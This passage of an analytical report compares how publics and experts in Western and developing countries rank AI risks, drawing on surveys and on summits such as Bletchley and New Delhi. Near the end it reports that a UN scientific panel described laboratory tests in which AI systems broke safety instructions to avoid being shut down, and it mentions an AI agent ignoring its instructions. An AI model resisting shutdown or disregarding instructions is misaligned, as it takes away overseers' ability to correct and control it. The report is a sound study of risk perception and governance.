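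The Public First poll of June 2026 comes closer to measuring fear. According to GZERO Media, the most common worries across its 15 countries included job displacement, misuse and the loss of human control over advanced AI. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. GZERO Media's account suggests, but does not confirm, that they used their own words rather than agreeing with a statement on a list.

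Only five of the 15 countries were Western, and seven were developing, so a fear confined to the West would probably not have been one of the most common. But neither GZERO Media nor Dahlkamp gives the share who feared loss of control in each country, so the fear could be common in Vietnam and rare in Nigeria, or the reverse.

American companies build many of the most advanced AI systems, yet Dahlkamp reports that Americans most feared misinformation, deepfakes and job loss. Loss of control may have come close behind. Similarly, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that fewer Americans worried about risks to human civilisation than about misinformation, jobs or data privacy.

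AI also ranks low when pollsters ask people in the West what might end humanity. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that only 9% to 16% of people in each Western country it covered put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the West is preoccupied with killer machines. It also shows that answers depend heavily on the question's format. Many people say AI could destroy humanity when asked about AI alone, but a list makes them compare it with nuclear weapons, which have been a familiar danger for 80 years.

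People may want governments to act on a danger they rank low. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But human control is easy to support when respondents don't have to give anything up for it, and the figure does not show how many Americans would put it ahead of protecting jobs or stopping fraud.

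The evidence also doesn't show that Westerners rank loss of control differently from people elsewhere. Americans appear to worry more about misuse than about loss of control. We don't know whether Indians, Brazilians or Nigerians do too, because Ipsos's list had no item on AI misuse and the published accounts of the Public First poll don't give rankings for those countries.

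## What experts say, and which experts were asked

Specialists might rank AI's risks better than the public does, because they know more about the technology and have thought about it for longer. But most surveys of experts rely heavily on people in North America and Europe, so they reveal little about which risks a computer scientist in Lagos or a digital rights lawyer in Jakarta would rank first. The other evidence comes from surveys of executives and officials, most of whom are not AI specialists, and from the writings of individual researchers.

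### How surveys find their experts

Pollsters can sample a country's adults by household, but there is no list of the world's AI experts to sample from. Survey organisers therefore use shortcuts that favour people in rich countries.

Some survey organisers write to everyone who has recently published at the leading AI conferences, which gives them a long list and a clear rule for who belongs on it. But a conference paper usually takes expensive computing, good English and colleagues who know what reviewers want. An engineer who builds fraud detection software for a bank in Dhaka may know a great deal about how AI fails there without having submitted a paper. The method also misses most of the lawyers and economists who study how AI affects people.

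When international organisations survey experts, they tend to start with people they already know, such as former advisers and speakers at their meetings. A researcher in Geneva or New York can join these networks far more easily than one in Cochabamba. Organisers can reach more people by asking respondents to nominate others, which may lead them to a Kenyan specialist the organisation didn't know. But people often recommend colleagues who share their field, language and opinions. Nobody knows how many AI experts Kenya has, so organisers cannot tell how well the ones they reach represent the rest.

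Few organisers publish their respondents' regions. The table compares two surveys whose organisers do. The AI Risk Global Pulse Check is a United Nations survey of AI experts. The second survey covers academics, business people and officials in the network of the World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly Davos meeting. According to the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 1,302 people answered the Forum's survey in August and September 2025.

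| Region | UN Pulse Check, by nationality (%) | World Economic Forum, by residence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Western group (UN); Europe, North America and Oceania (Forum) | 50 | 61 |
| Africa (Forum: south of the Sahara only) | 19 | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 10 |
| Asia-Pacific (UN); eastern, south-eastern and southern Asia (Forum) | 18 | 20 |
| Eastern Europe (UN); Middle East and North Africa (Forum) | 4 | 5 |

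Southern Asia, home to about a quarter of the world's people, supplied only 7% of the Forum's respondents, or about 90 people.

### The UN Pulse Check

The office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy ran the Pulse Check survey for the UN advisory body in May 2024. It invited people from its own and the advisory body's networks, including those who had joined the body's expert discussions. On the advice of early respondents and regional networks, it kept inviting people while the survey was open, especially people from regions that AI debates often leave out. In 13 days it collected 348 responses from people of 68 nationalities or countries of residence.

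The survey had a better regional balance than most expert surveys, but very few respondents per country. The United States had 72 respondents, more than all of Africa (67). India had 16, China 14 and South Africa 11. South Africa came last on the published list of the most common nationalities, so Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia probably had no more than 11 each.

The UN's Western group also doesn't match the set of rich countries. It includes Turkey, a developing country, while Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, which are rich, belong to the Asia-Pacific group. Of the 173 respondents from outside the Western group, 38 lived in a Western-group country. A Nigerian professor in Toronto counts as an African expert even if all her recent work concerns Canada, though she may still know Lagos well.

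On a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), respondents rated their concern that each of 14 harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The table gives the average ratings, with each harm's rank in brackets.

| Harm | Western group | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the reliability of information | 4.28 (1) | 4.23 (4) | 4.03 (6) | 4.13 (1) |
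| Inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI | 4.06 (2) | 4.29 (2) | 4.20 (2=) | 4.02 (2) |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 4.03 (3) | 4.45 (1) | 4.43 (1) | 3.93 (4) |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 4.00 (4) | 4.12 (5) | 4.20 (2=) | 3.95 (3) |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 3.80 (5) | 4.10 (6) | 4.00 (7) | 3.57 (9) |
| Discrimination | 3.79 (6) | 4.24 (3) | 4.17 (4) | 3.74 (7) |
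| Human rights violations | 3.70 (7) | 4.08 (7) | 4.10 (5) | 3.51 (10) |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 3.54 (8) | 3.94 (9) | 3.90 (9) | 3.77 (6) |
| Wrong information or analysis in critical fields | 3.53 (9) | 4.03 (8) | 3.71 (10) | 3.87 (5) |
| Environmental harm | 3.51 (10) | 3.87 (10) | 3.62 (11) | 3.23 (13) |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 3.49 (11) | 3.75 (11) | 3.23 (13) | 3.69 (8) |
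| Harm to workers | 3.36 (12) | 3.58 (12) | 3.96 (8) | 3.37 (11) |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 3.04 (13) | 3.02 (14) | 2.93 (14) | 3.00 (14) |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 2.95 (14) | 3.32 (13) | 3.33 (12) | 3.31 (12) |

Experts inside and outside the Western group ranked the harms in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings. The same four harms top both lists, though Western experts put damage to information first and the others, taken together, put armed conflict first.

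The ratings behind that combined figure differed by region. African and Latin American experts rated armed conflict about half a point higher than Asia-Pacific experts did. African experts also ranked discrimination third, while the Western group ranked it sixth. Latin American experts worried more than the rest about harm to workers, but only 30 took part. Even if they were a random sample of the region's experts, each of their average ratings could be off by about 0.36 points.

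Experts seem to disagree with the public about jobs more than they disagree with experts in other regions. Harm to workers ranked 12th of 14 among African experts, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found that job loss ranked first or joint first among the public in Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt. Experts may have expected job losses to take longer than 18 months. They may also feel more secure in their own jobs than most people do.

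Unintended autonomous actions by AI, the listed harm closest to loss of control, ranked near the bottom in every region. Western experts rated it lower on average than experts in Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific did, which does not fit the idea that loss of control is mainly a Western worry. Part of the gap may come from answering habits, because respondents outside the Western group gave higher ratings to 12 of the 14 harms, and their ratings across all 14 were 0.13 points higher on average. Subtracting that average leaves a gap of about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

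The 18-month limit probably pushed this item down the list. An expert who feared in 2024 that AI would escape human control in 2032 had good reason to give it a low rating in the UN survey. In the Forum's survey, respondents ranked AI 30th of 33 global risks over two years but 5th over ten years, the largest rise of any risk.

Respondents' ratings differed more by gender than by region. Women rated all 14 harms higher than men did, by an average of 0.35 points, nearly three times the gap between the rest of the world and the Western group. The difference was largest for human rights violations, at 0.63 points. The UN survey had almost the same proportion of women in both regional groups, so gender does not distort its comparison between them. But a survey that recruited mostly men in Africa and mostly women in Europe could easily have found Europeans more worried.

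About three quarters of the Pulse Check's respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of technology, including AI, and only 36% had technical expertise in training or developing AI. Those with technical expertise were slightly less concerned about most of the harms. The results therefore mainly reflect the views of people who work on AI policy, and a survey of engineers might produce different ones.

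### What AI researchers worry about most

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers in industry, universities and government an open-ended question: "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers from more than 90 countries by hand into categories (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The table gives some of them.

| Concern | Share of answers that mentioned it (%) |
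|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1 |
| Bias | 4.5 |
| Aligning AI with human values and controlling it | 4.0 |
| Concentration of power | 3.9 |
| Inequality | 3.8 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Fraud | 0.9 |
| Lack of public involvement in AI governance | 0.1 |

Karanam argues that the results correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with human extinction. The share who mentioned existential risk, 3%, was similar in universities and industry, and no single worry dominated.

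But the figure understates concern about losing control of AI, because the team counted existential risk separately from problems of alignment and control. Between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers mentioned at least one of the two, depending on how many mentioned both. At the upper end, the combined share would be slightly larger than the share for jobs. The percentages for other worries also depend on how the team drew its categories. For example, fraud and malicious use are separate categories, though a voice-cloning scam could belong in either.

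The answers were often vague. Many respondents wrote about misuse without saying who would misuse AI or how, and Karanam notes that it was often unclear whether they meant deliberate harm.

Karanam gives no regional breakdown, so the results do not show whether researchers in India or Brazil answered differently from those in the United States. About four people in the whole survey mentioned the lack of public involvement in AI governance. Respondents were naming their greatest worry, so the others did not necessarily oppose public involvement.

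### The 5% chance of extinction

A 2023 survey by the research organisation AI Impacts had left a much more alarming impression. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 of them, or roughly 14%, responded. All had presented or published work at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Half the respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

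This result is compatible with the one from UCL. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud. The questions also differed, since AI Impacts asked specifically about extinction and UCL asked an open question. Finding out whether the same people hold both views would require asking them both questions.

Several specialists objected to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. He thought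 such speculation distracted from urgent present problems.

Other critics pointed to the survey's funding. AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a threat to human survival.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She thought at least one survey should ask, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She added that she had written a detailed account of the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people assumed. In response to criticism of earlier rounds, the team had invited more researchers and covered more conferences.

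The objections weaken the 5% figure more as a forecast than as a record of opinion. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk, and the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers. The survey still shows that many of the researchers who answered would not rule out catastrophe. The 86% who did not reply might have answered differently, because people with strong feelings about extinction may have been more likely to reply.

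The objection that matters most for developing countries came from Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics and fairness. Those conferences probably feature more research than technical ones on how AI affects poor borrowers or speakers of neglected languages, so including them might have changed the mix of experts and their answers.

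The Scientific American article gives no regional breakdown of the extinction estimates. In the survey's first round, in 2016, researchers from Asia expected human-level AI decades earlier than those from North America did. So expert opinion can differ by region, but that question was about timing rather than danger.

### Risk professionals and company executives

Two larger surveys cover many more developing countries, but most of their respondents are not AI experts. For its first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 people in government, business, universities and civil society in 136 countries. The organisers used academic and professional networks to find people with professional experience in risk, and told them in the questionnaire that they needed no specialist knowledge.

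Respondents judged how likely and how severe 28 global risks would be by 2050. Inaction on climate change came first, misinformation and disinformation came third, and "Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" came 17th. Because the question combined AI with other new technologies, some respondents may have been thinking of gene editing or quantum computers.

AI and frontier technologies made the regional top ten only in eastern and south-eastern Asia and in North Africa and western Asia. They were missing from the top ten in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, and central and southern Asia, but also in Europe and North America. AI's absence from most developing regions' lists therefore doesn't indicate that they differ from the West.

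About 42% of respondents thought AI would harm a large part of humanity within one to seven years, the highest share for any risk in that period. The United Nations also counted AI among 11 important risks for which international institutions are poorly prepared.

The questionnaire asked people to choose the five risks that international institutions should tackle first. Their answers would be especially useful for judging whether wider participation might change priorities, but the report's main ranking is based on likelihood and severity instead. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reports that the UN released the results in July 2025 and promised a second edition by December 2026.

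The World Economic Forum runs a separate survey of company executives. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years, from a list of 34. The table shows where adverse outcomes of AI ranked and which risks they chose most often.

| Country | AI's rank | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|---|
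| Indonesia | 3rd | Lack of economic opportunity or jobs | Insufficient public services |
| Kenya | 5th | Lack of economic opportunity or jobs | Insufficient public services |
| Nigeria | Below 5th | Lack of economic opportunity or jobs | Insufficient public services |
| India | Below 5th | Cyber insecurity | Inequality |
| Brazil | Below 5th | Economic downturn | Insufficient public services |
| Germany | 1st | AI | Economic downturn |
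| United States | 4th | Economic downturn | Decline in health and well-being |
| United Kingdom | Below 5th | Economic downturn | Insufficient public services |
| Japan | Below 5th | Shortage of workers or skills | Extreme weather |

Executives in 20 economies placed AI among the top five risks. Eleven of these economies are developing and nine are high-income, so the results do not divide rich countries from developing ones. Of the nine, only Belgium, Germany and the United States are Western. Executives in Germany, Kuwait and Vietnam ranked AI first.

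AI's average rank was higher in South-East Asia than in any other region, and it was in the top five in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Gallup International's survey also found people in the Philippines and Indonesia very worried about AI taking their jobs, though people in Thailand were divided. Executives ranked AI second in Ghana and third in Rwanda, a low-income country that the main public surveys of AI leave out.

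Executives who rank AI low may still consider it harmful. Those in Lagos also have unemployment, crime and a weak economy to worry about. An executive who expects AI to destroy jobs may choose "lack of economic opportunity" instead of AI, and one who fears deepfakes may choose "misinformation and disinformation". In India, executives worried about AI-assisted hacking could have chosen "cyber insecurity", the top risk there.

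The respondents run companies, and their worries may differ from their employees'. A bank director in Nairobi may worry about criminals using AI against the bank, while its call centre staff may worry about losing their jobs to AI. The samples are also small, averaging about 95 people per economy. If a quarter of a country's executives chose AI, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, enough to move AI several places in the ranking where other risks have similar scores.

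### Six reasons to worry about advanced AI

Surveys rarely record why experts hold their views. Some specialists from developing countries have explained their reasons in writing, including Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Cecil Abungu, one of the two lead authors, coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety, and two of his co-authors have worked there.

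The paper is about AI that can do economically valuable work at or above human level, which Abungu and colleagues expected within five to ten years. They argue that such systems would disproportionately harm countries that already have weak institutions, frequent armed conflict or economies built on cheap labour. They identify six dangers:

- a harsher economic future, as AI removes the advantage of low wages;
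- more destructive armed conflict;
- repressive governments that are harder to remove;
- manipulation on an unprecedented scale, in societies where trust in technology is high;
- deeper subordination of local cultures;
- AI systems that act against human values, possibly causing human extinction.

The economic argument starts with cheap labour, which attracts work to many poorer countries. Suppose it costs a British company $3 to have a call answered in Manchester and $1 in Nairobi, so it sends the call to Nairobi. If AI can answer it for 10 cents, the difference in wages no longer matters, and the company has no reason to pay anyone in Nairobi.

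Abungu and colleagues expect AI to threaten outsourced office work first, then factory work as AI-controlled robots improve. Poorer countries would lose export income, while most of the gains would go to countries that build AI or have the infrastructure and skilled workers to use it well. With weaker economies, poorer countries would also have less power to bargain for a share of the gains.

This prediction draws on economic theory and early signs of automation. The outcome also depends on whether AI's benefits reach enough people in poorer countries to make up for lost exports. Abungu and colleagues doubt that they will, because richer countries are better placed to profit.

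They argue that AI could increase the number, scale and severity of wars where fighting is already common. They cite about 31 conflicts involving states in Africa in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. African experts gave armed conflict high ratings in the Pulse Check, which fits this concern but does not show that the prediction is correct.

The argument about uncontrolled AI, by contrast, does not depend on conditions in poor countries. Developers have no foolproof way to make the most advanced systems act in line with human values, and a disaster on the scale of extinction would kill people in both Niger and Norway. Niger's government has as much reason as Norway's to want to prevent it, but far less influence over the companies building the systems.

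Five of the six dangers could arise even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted, so a government can accept most of the argument without believing that AI will escape human control. Abungu and colleagues do not say how likely each danger is or which one governments should address first. They acknowledge that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these countries' attention and money.

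### Present harms and lack of access

Other specialists from developing countries focus first on the AI that people already use or cannot use. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist born in Ethiopia, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western technology companies bring systems to Africa that reflect foreign values and interests. In her view, these imports hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software.

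Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist also born in Ethiopia, goes further. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence already harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, and that companies use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

Some researchers think the pressing problem is that AI barely works in their languages. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Wilhelmina Nekoto, Vukosi Marivate and dozens of colleagues from across Africa describe how they produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages. They worked with people who spoke the languages but often had no formal training in machine translation. They do not rank AI's dangers, but they treat exclusion from the technology as a problem worth solving now.

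A second UN survey suggests that many experts expect unequal benefits. In August 2024 the UN asked experts to rate how much AI would contribute to various goals over the next three years, from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative impact). For scientific discovery, the average rating was 3.25 for high- and upper-middle-income countries and 2.29 for poorer ones. For economic activity, it was 2.96 and 2.40. Only the 78 respondents who reported specific knowledge of poorer countries answered for them.

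Whether experts stress present harms or future AI does not simply depend on whether they come from developing countries or the West. In Amsterdam, Van Erven put present problems first, while Abungu and Iradukunda urge African governments to prepare for much more powerful systems. Birhane and Abungu also share some concerns, including economic dependence and the spread of foreign values.

Experts would disagree most where work on one risk takes money or attention from work on another. A government with a single team of AI specialists might have to choose between testing loan software for bias and studying how to respond to an uncontrolled AI system. It could address both risks by requiring companies to report serious failures, since the same rule could cover a biased lending program and an AI agent that ignored its instructions. The choice also depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives,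 and experts in every region disagree about that.

### How much the expert rankings can show

Two surveys of AI specialists, the Pulse Check and the UCL survey, asked different questions, but both give some support to the view that experts worry more about deliberate harm and false information than about AI acting on its own. The support is limited because the Pulse Check looked only 18 months ahead and the UCL survey split loss of control between categories.

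There is no good evidence that specialists in developing countries rank AI's risks very differently from Western specialists. The Pulse Check found similar rankings, though experts in Africa and Latin America put more emphasis on armed conflict and discrimination. But its organisers chose whom to invite, and people involved with the UN may resemble one another more than they resemble other experts in their own countries.

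The samples are too small to describe expert opinion in any single developing country. Even if 11 Kenyans had taken part in the Pulse Check and been a random sample of Kenya's AI experts, each of their average ratings could be off by about 0.6 points. That is more than the gap between the first and ninth harms on the list in the African results.

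## Whether wider participation would change governance priorities

Wider participation could change governance priorities even though experts in different regions rank AI's risks in much the same order. When India hosted the main international AI summit in February 2026, its agenda differed sharply from the one Britain had set at Bletchley Park in 2023. Governments bring to negotiations aims that surveys of risk do not measure.

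### From a survey to a budget in four steps

The argument that wider participation would change priorities depends on four claims: risk rankings differ between countries, the differences are real, delegates express them, and international bodies change their agendas, texts or spending as a result.

All four must hold for the argument to work. If each had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all four holding would be about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

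The publics of some developing countries rank AI risks differently from those of rich countries. In the Melbourne survey, Nigerians put job loss first or joint first, while Brazilians followed the same pattern as Germans and Americans. Judging by public opinion, including Nigeria in international governance might move jobs up the agenda, but including Brazil would not.

The second step is uncertain because most of the rankings come from online panels and adjacent risks are often only a point or two apart. Kenya appears to have no published public ranking that covers misuse, job loss and loss of control together.

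The third step of the argument is the weakest, because delegates from developing countries mostly press for something else. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) sets out three priorities for developing countries. One is AI's economic impact, including whether companies profit by replacing workers and who earns money from poorer countries' data. The others are access to AI with a fair share of its benefits, and the confusing number of forums that discuss AI rules. Danish works for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. He also cites a statement by Uruguay for the G77, the developing countries' coalition at the UN. The statement stressed cooperation, fair access and narrower digital divides. Neither list includes fraud or loss of control.

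The public seems to give access less priority than officials do. Disadvantage from unequal access to AI ranked 11th of the 13 harms in the Melbourne survey, though that figure combines rich and poor countries. The mismatch may come partly from the questions each group is asked. A Ugandan official at a conference on cooperation may ask for cheap computing power because her ministry cannot build anything without it, while a Kampala shopkeeper who hears a list of AI's harms may think first of a caller who tried to cheat him.

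Some delegates may have no national position to present and may therefore accept the host's draft. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The fourth step can therefore happen without the first three. A new agenda at a summit hosted by a developing country shows what the government, and perhaps its allies, wanted, but not that the country's people rank AI's dangers differently.

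### Counting countries or counting people

Even if publics do differ, the world's overall opinion depends on how one combines them. In the 2025 survey by Poushter and colleagues, 50% of Americans and 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI. If each country counts equally, the average is 34.5%:

(50 + 19) ÷ 2 = 34.5

If each person counts equally, India's population of about 1,450 million outweighs the 340 million people in the United States, and the average drops to about 25%:

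(340 × 50 + 1,450 × 19) ÷ (340 + 1,450) = 24.9

The same calculation works for a larger group. The next table lists five developing and five Western countries with approximate populations.

| Country | More concerned than excited (%) | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 19 | 1,450 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 280 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 230 |
| Brazil | 48 | 210 |
| Kenya | 31 | 56 |
| United States | 50 | 340 |
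| Germany | 29 | 84 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 69 |
| France | 35 | 68 |
| Australia | 49 | 27 |

These figures produce the following averages.

| Group | Each country counts equally (%) | Each person counts equally (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five developing countries | 31 | 24 |
| Five Western countries | 40 | 44 |
| All ten | 36 | 28 |
| All ten except India | 37 | 38 |

Weighting the countries by population instead of equally doubles the gap between the two groups, from about 10 points to 20, mostly because of the size of India and the United States. India has just over half the population of the ten countries, and without it the two methods give almost the same result. The population-weighted average therefore depends heavily on one survey question in India, and 26% of respondents there did not answer it. Excluding them would raise the average for all ten countries from 28% to 32%.

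An agenda depends more on the order of concerns than on their level, and the way votes are counted can also change that order. In the Google survey of autumn 2025, the top concern was weaker thinking and writing skills in Nigeria, South Africa and Britain; criminal or harmful use of AI in Brazil and the United States; and harm to artists in India. If each of these six countries had one vote for its top concern, weaker skills would win with three votes, against two for criminal use and one for harm to artists. If votes were in proportion to population, harm to artists would win on India's vote alone. Without India, criminal use would win the population-weighted vote.

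The Indian result is especially fragile, because harm to artists led the next concern there by only 0.04 points on a ten-point scale. A population-weighted average of the ratings is less sensitive to such a small lead. By that method, criminal use and weaker skills tie for first place at 7.06, and harm to artists ranks lower. Because the top concern depends on how the ratings are combined, anyone reporting what the world fears most about AI should specify the method.

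Giving each state one vote, as the UN General Assembly does, stops a few large countries from deciding everything, but it also gives Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, the same weight as India. Weighting countries by population gives a Kenyan and an Indian equal say, but Kenya's distinctive worries would then hardly affect the total.

### Whom people trust to write the rules

Surveys of trust show more directly what people want governments to do. The next table gives the percentage of respondents who trust each country, government or body to regulate AI. The figures for people's own government come from the 2025 Ipsos survey that Stanford HAI reports, and the rest come from Poushter and colleagues. A dash means that Ipsos did not survey the country.

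| Respondents in | Own country (Pew) | Own government (Ipsos) | European Union (Pew) | United States (Pew) | China (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 65 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 76 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| South Africa | 64 | 55 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Kenya | 54 | – | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 46 | – | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Brazil | 36 | 48 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 39 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
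| United States | 44 | 31 | 43 | 44 | 13 |

The two surveys often give different results for the same country. Pew asked about trust in the country to regulate AI effectively, while Ipsos asked about trust in the government to regulate it responsibly. Ipsos also reached a more connected group in the developing countries. Comparing Pew's 89% for India with Ipsos's 31% for the United States gives a gap of 58 points. The gap between the two countries is smaller within a single survey, but still large, at 45 points in Pew and 34 in Ipsos.

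Trust in government varies across developing countries. Indians and Indonesians trust their own governments, but Brazilians trust theirs less than Americans do in Pew's survey. Nigerians are much more willing to trust the United States, China or the European Union than Nigeria itself. A tendency to agree with survey questions cannot explain the Nigerian pattern, because the same people were asked about all four and trusted their own country least.

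If Indians trust their government to keep AI in check, they may see little reason to accept international safety rules. By the same reasoning, Nigerians might welcome such rules because they doubt their own government's ability to make good ones. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested them by asking the same people whether they trust their government on AI and whether they support international rules.

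The indirect evidence does not support the first idea. The Google survey asked people to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation. According to Stanford HAI's figures, 54% of Indians chose regulation, the highest share in the 21 countries, despite their high trust in government. In Nigeria only 29% did, the lowest share. Across the 19 countries in both this survey and the Ipsos one, the correlation between trust in government and preference for regulation works out at 0.10, which is almost no relationship. Low trust does not remove the demand for rules either. In a 2025 survey of all 50 American states, 41% of people thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far.

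This is only a partial test, because protecting an industry is a different goal from preventing a disaster. Someone who wants to protect Indian film studios from AI may have no view on how companies should test dangerous models.

Support for international rules is broad. In the 2024 poll by The Elders, 65% of respondents favoured more international governance of AI. The poll included Americans, but even if all of them had agreed, the average for Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa would have been about 56%. The poll's other three proposals had more support: a treaty on pandemics (77%), a UN fund for climate damage (75%) and complete nuclear disarmament (69%). In the Melbourne survey of 47 countries, 70% of people said AI needs regulation and only 43% considered existing laws adequate.

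None of these questions measured which danger respondents wanted the rules to address first, so a Brazilian who wants a treaty against deepfakes and an Indonesian who wants one to protect jobs would both count as supporters of international governance.

### What changed in New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed in November 2023, concentrated on the most capable AI models. It treated deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as the main sources of serious harm, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. A minor part of the text supported helping developing countries build their own AI skills.

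The India AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in the same series to take place in a developing country. South Centre reports that 92 countries had signed its main text, the New Delhi Declaration, by March. The declaration has seven themes:

- wider access to AI resources such as computing power;
- economic growth and social good;
- secure and trusted AI;
- AI for science;
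- access for social empowerment;
- skills and training;
- resilient and efficient AI systems.

Misuse and loss of control have no theme of their own, though both could fit under "secure and trusted AI". Jobs appear mainly as a training problem. The summit produced guiding principles on reskilling and a handbook on helping workers through the change. Leading AI companies promised to share what they learn about how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages and cultures.

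South Centre presents the summit as proof that developing countries' concerns can become central to the global agenda. The summit's priorities did differ from Bletchley's, but India's role as host may explain the difference better than the number of developing countries present. India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia had also signed the Bletchley text, and their presence alone had not shifted its focus to access.

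The shift also began before New Delhi, since the Paris summit of February 2025 had moved away from catastrophic risk towards access, work and the environment. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. France is a rich country, so the change did not require a developing country as host. However, India co-chaired the Paris summit, so its influence may have begun there.

The outcomes in New Delhi were also mostly voluntary. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries acquire AI skills, data and computing power. The UN panel's report puts the largest cloud companies' projected capital spending in 2026 at $770 billion, about 250 times as much. The fund was only a proposal, so New Delhi shows a change in agenda and wording but little change in spending.

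### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN's new scientific panel is a better test of whether a wider range of experts would neglect loss of control. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Seventeen come from developing countries, as defined by the World Bank's income groups, and 13 from Western ones. Eight are African, including Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, who helped build the translation benchmarks for African languages. Kenya and Indonesia have no member.

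The panel published its first report in July 2026. The report discusses unequal access at length, including the fact that 75% of the computing power of the largest AI clusters is in the United States. It also treats loss of control as a serious danger. It describes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and concludes that there is no reliable way to keep control over highly autonomous systems.

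The panel's two co-chairs gave similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or through malicious users (United Nations, 2026). Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, spoke of risks to "our species". Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report*, which the panel cites repeatedly, so the panel's emphasis on loss of control may partly reflect his influence.

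The panel's founding resolution restricts it to non-military uses of AI, so the most inclusive scientific body on AI cannot examine armed conflict, which African and Latin American experts ranked first in the UN's Pulse Check. This omission matters more than anything the panel chose to stress. The chain fails here at the fourth step, because a mandate can exclude a priority before any expert or delegate can raise it.

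Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, describes six months of consultations beforehand. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that choosing El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs was an attempt to shift influence away from the usual Western states. Bridging AI divides was one of the four official themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The Estonian co-chair also raised concern about control, calling for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight".

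Attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. In Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs give 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. If the higher country count is right, many of the 118 states that had joined none of the earlier initiatives must have taken part, because at most 75 of the 163 countries could have been other UN members.

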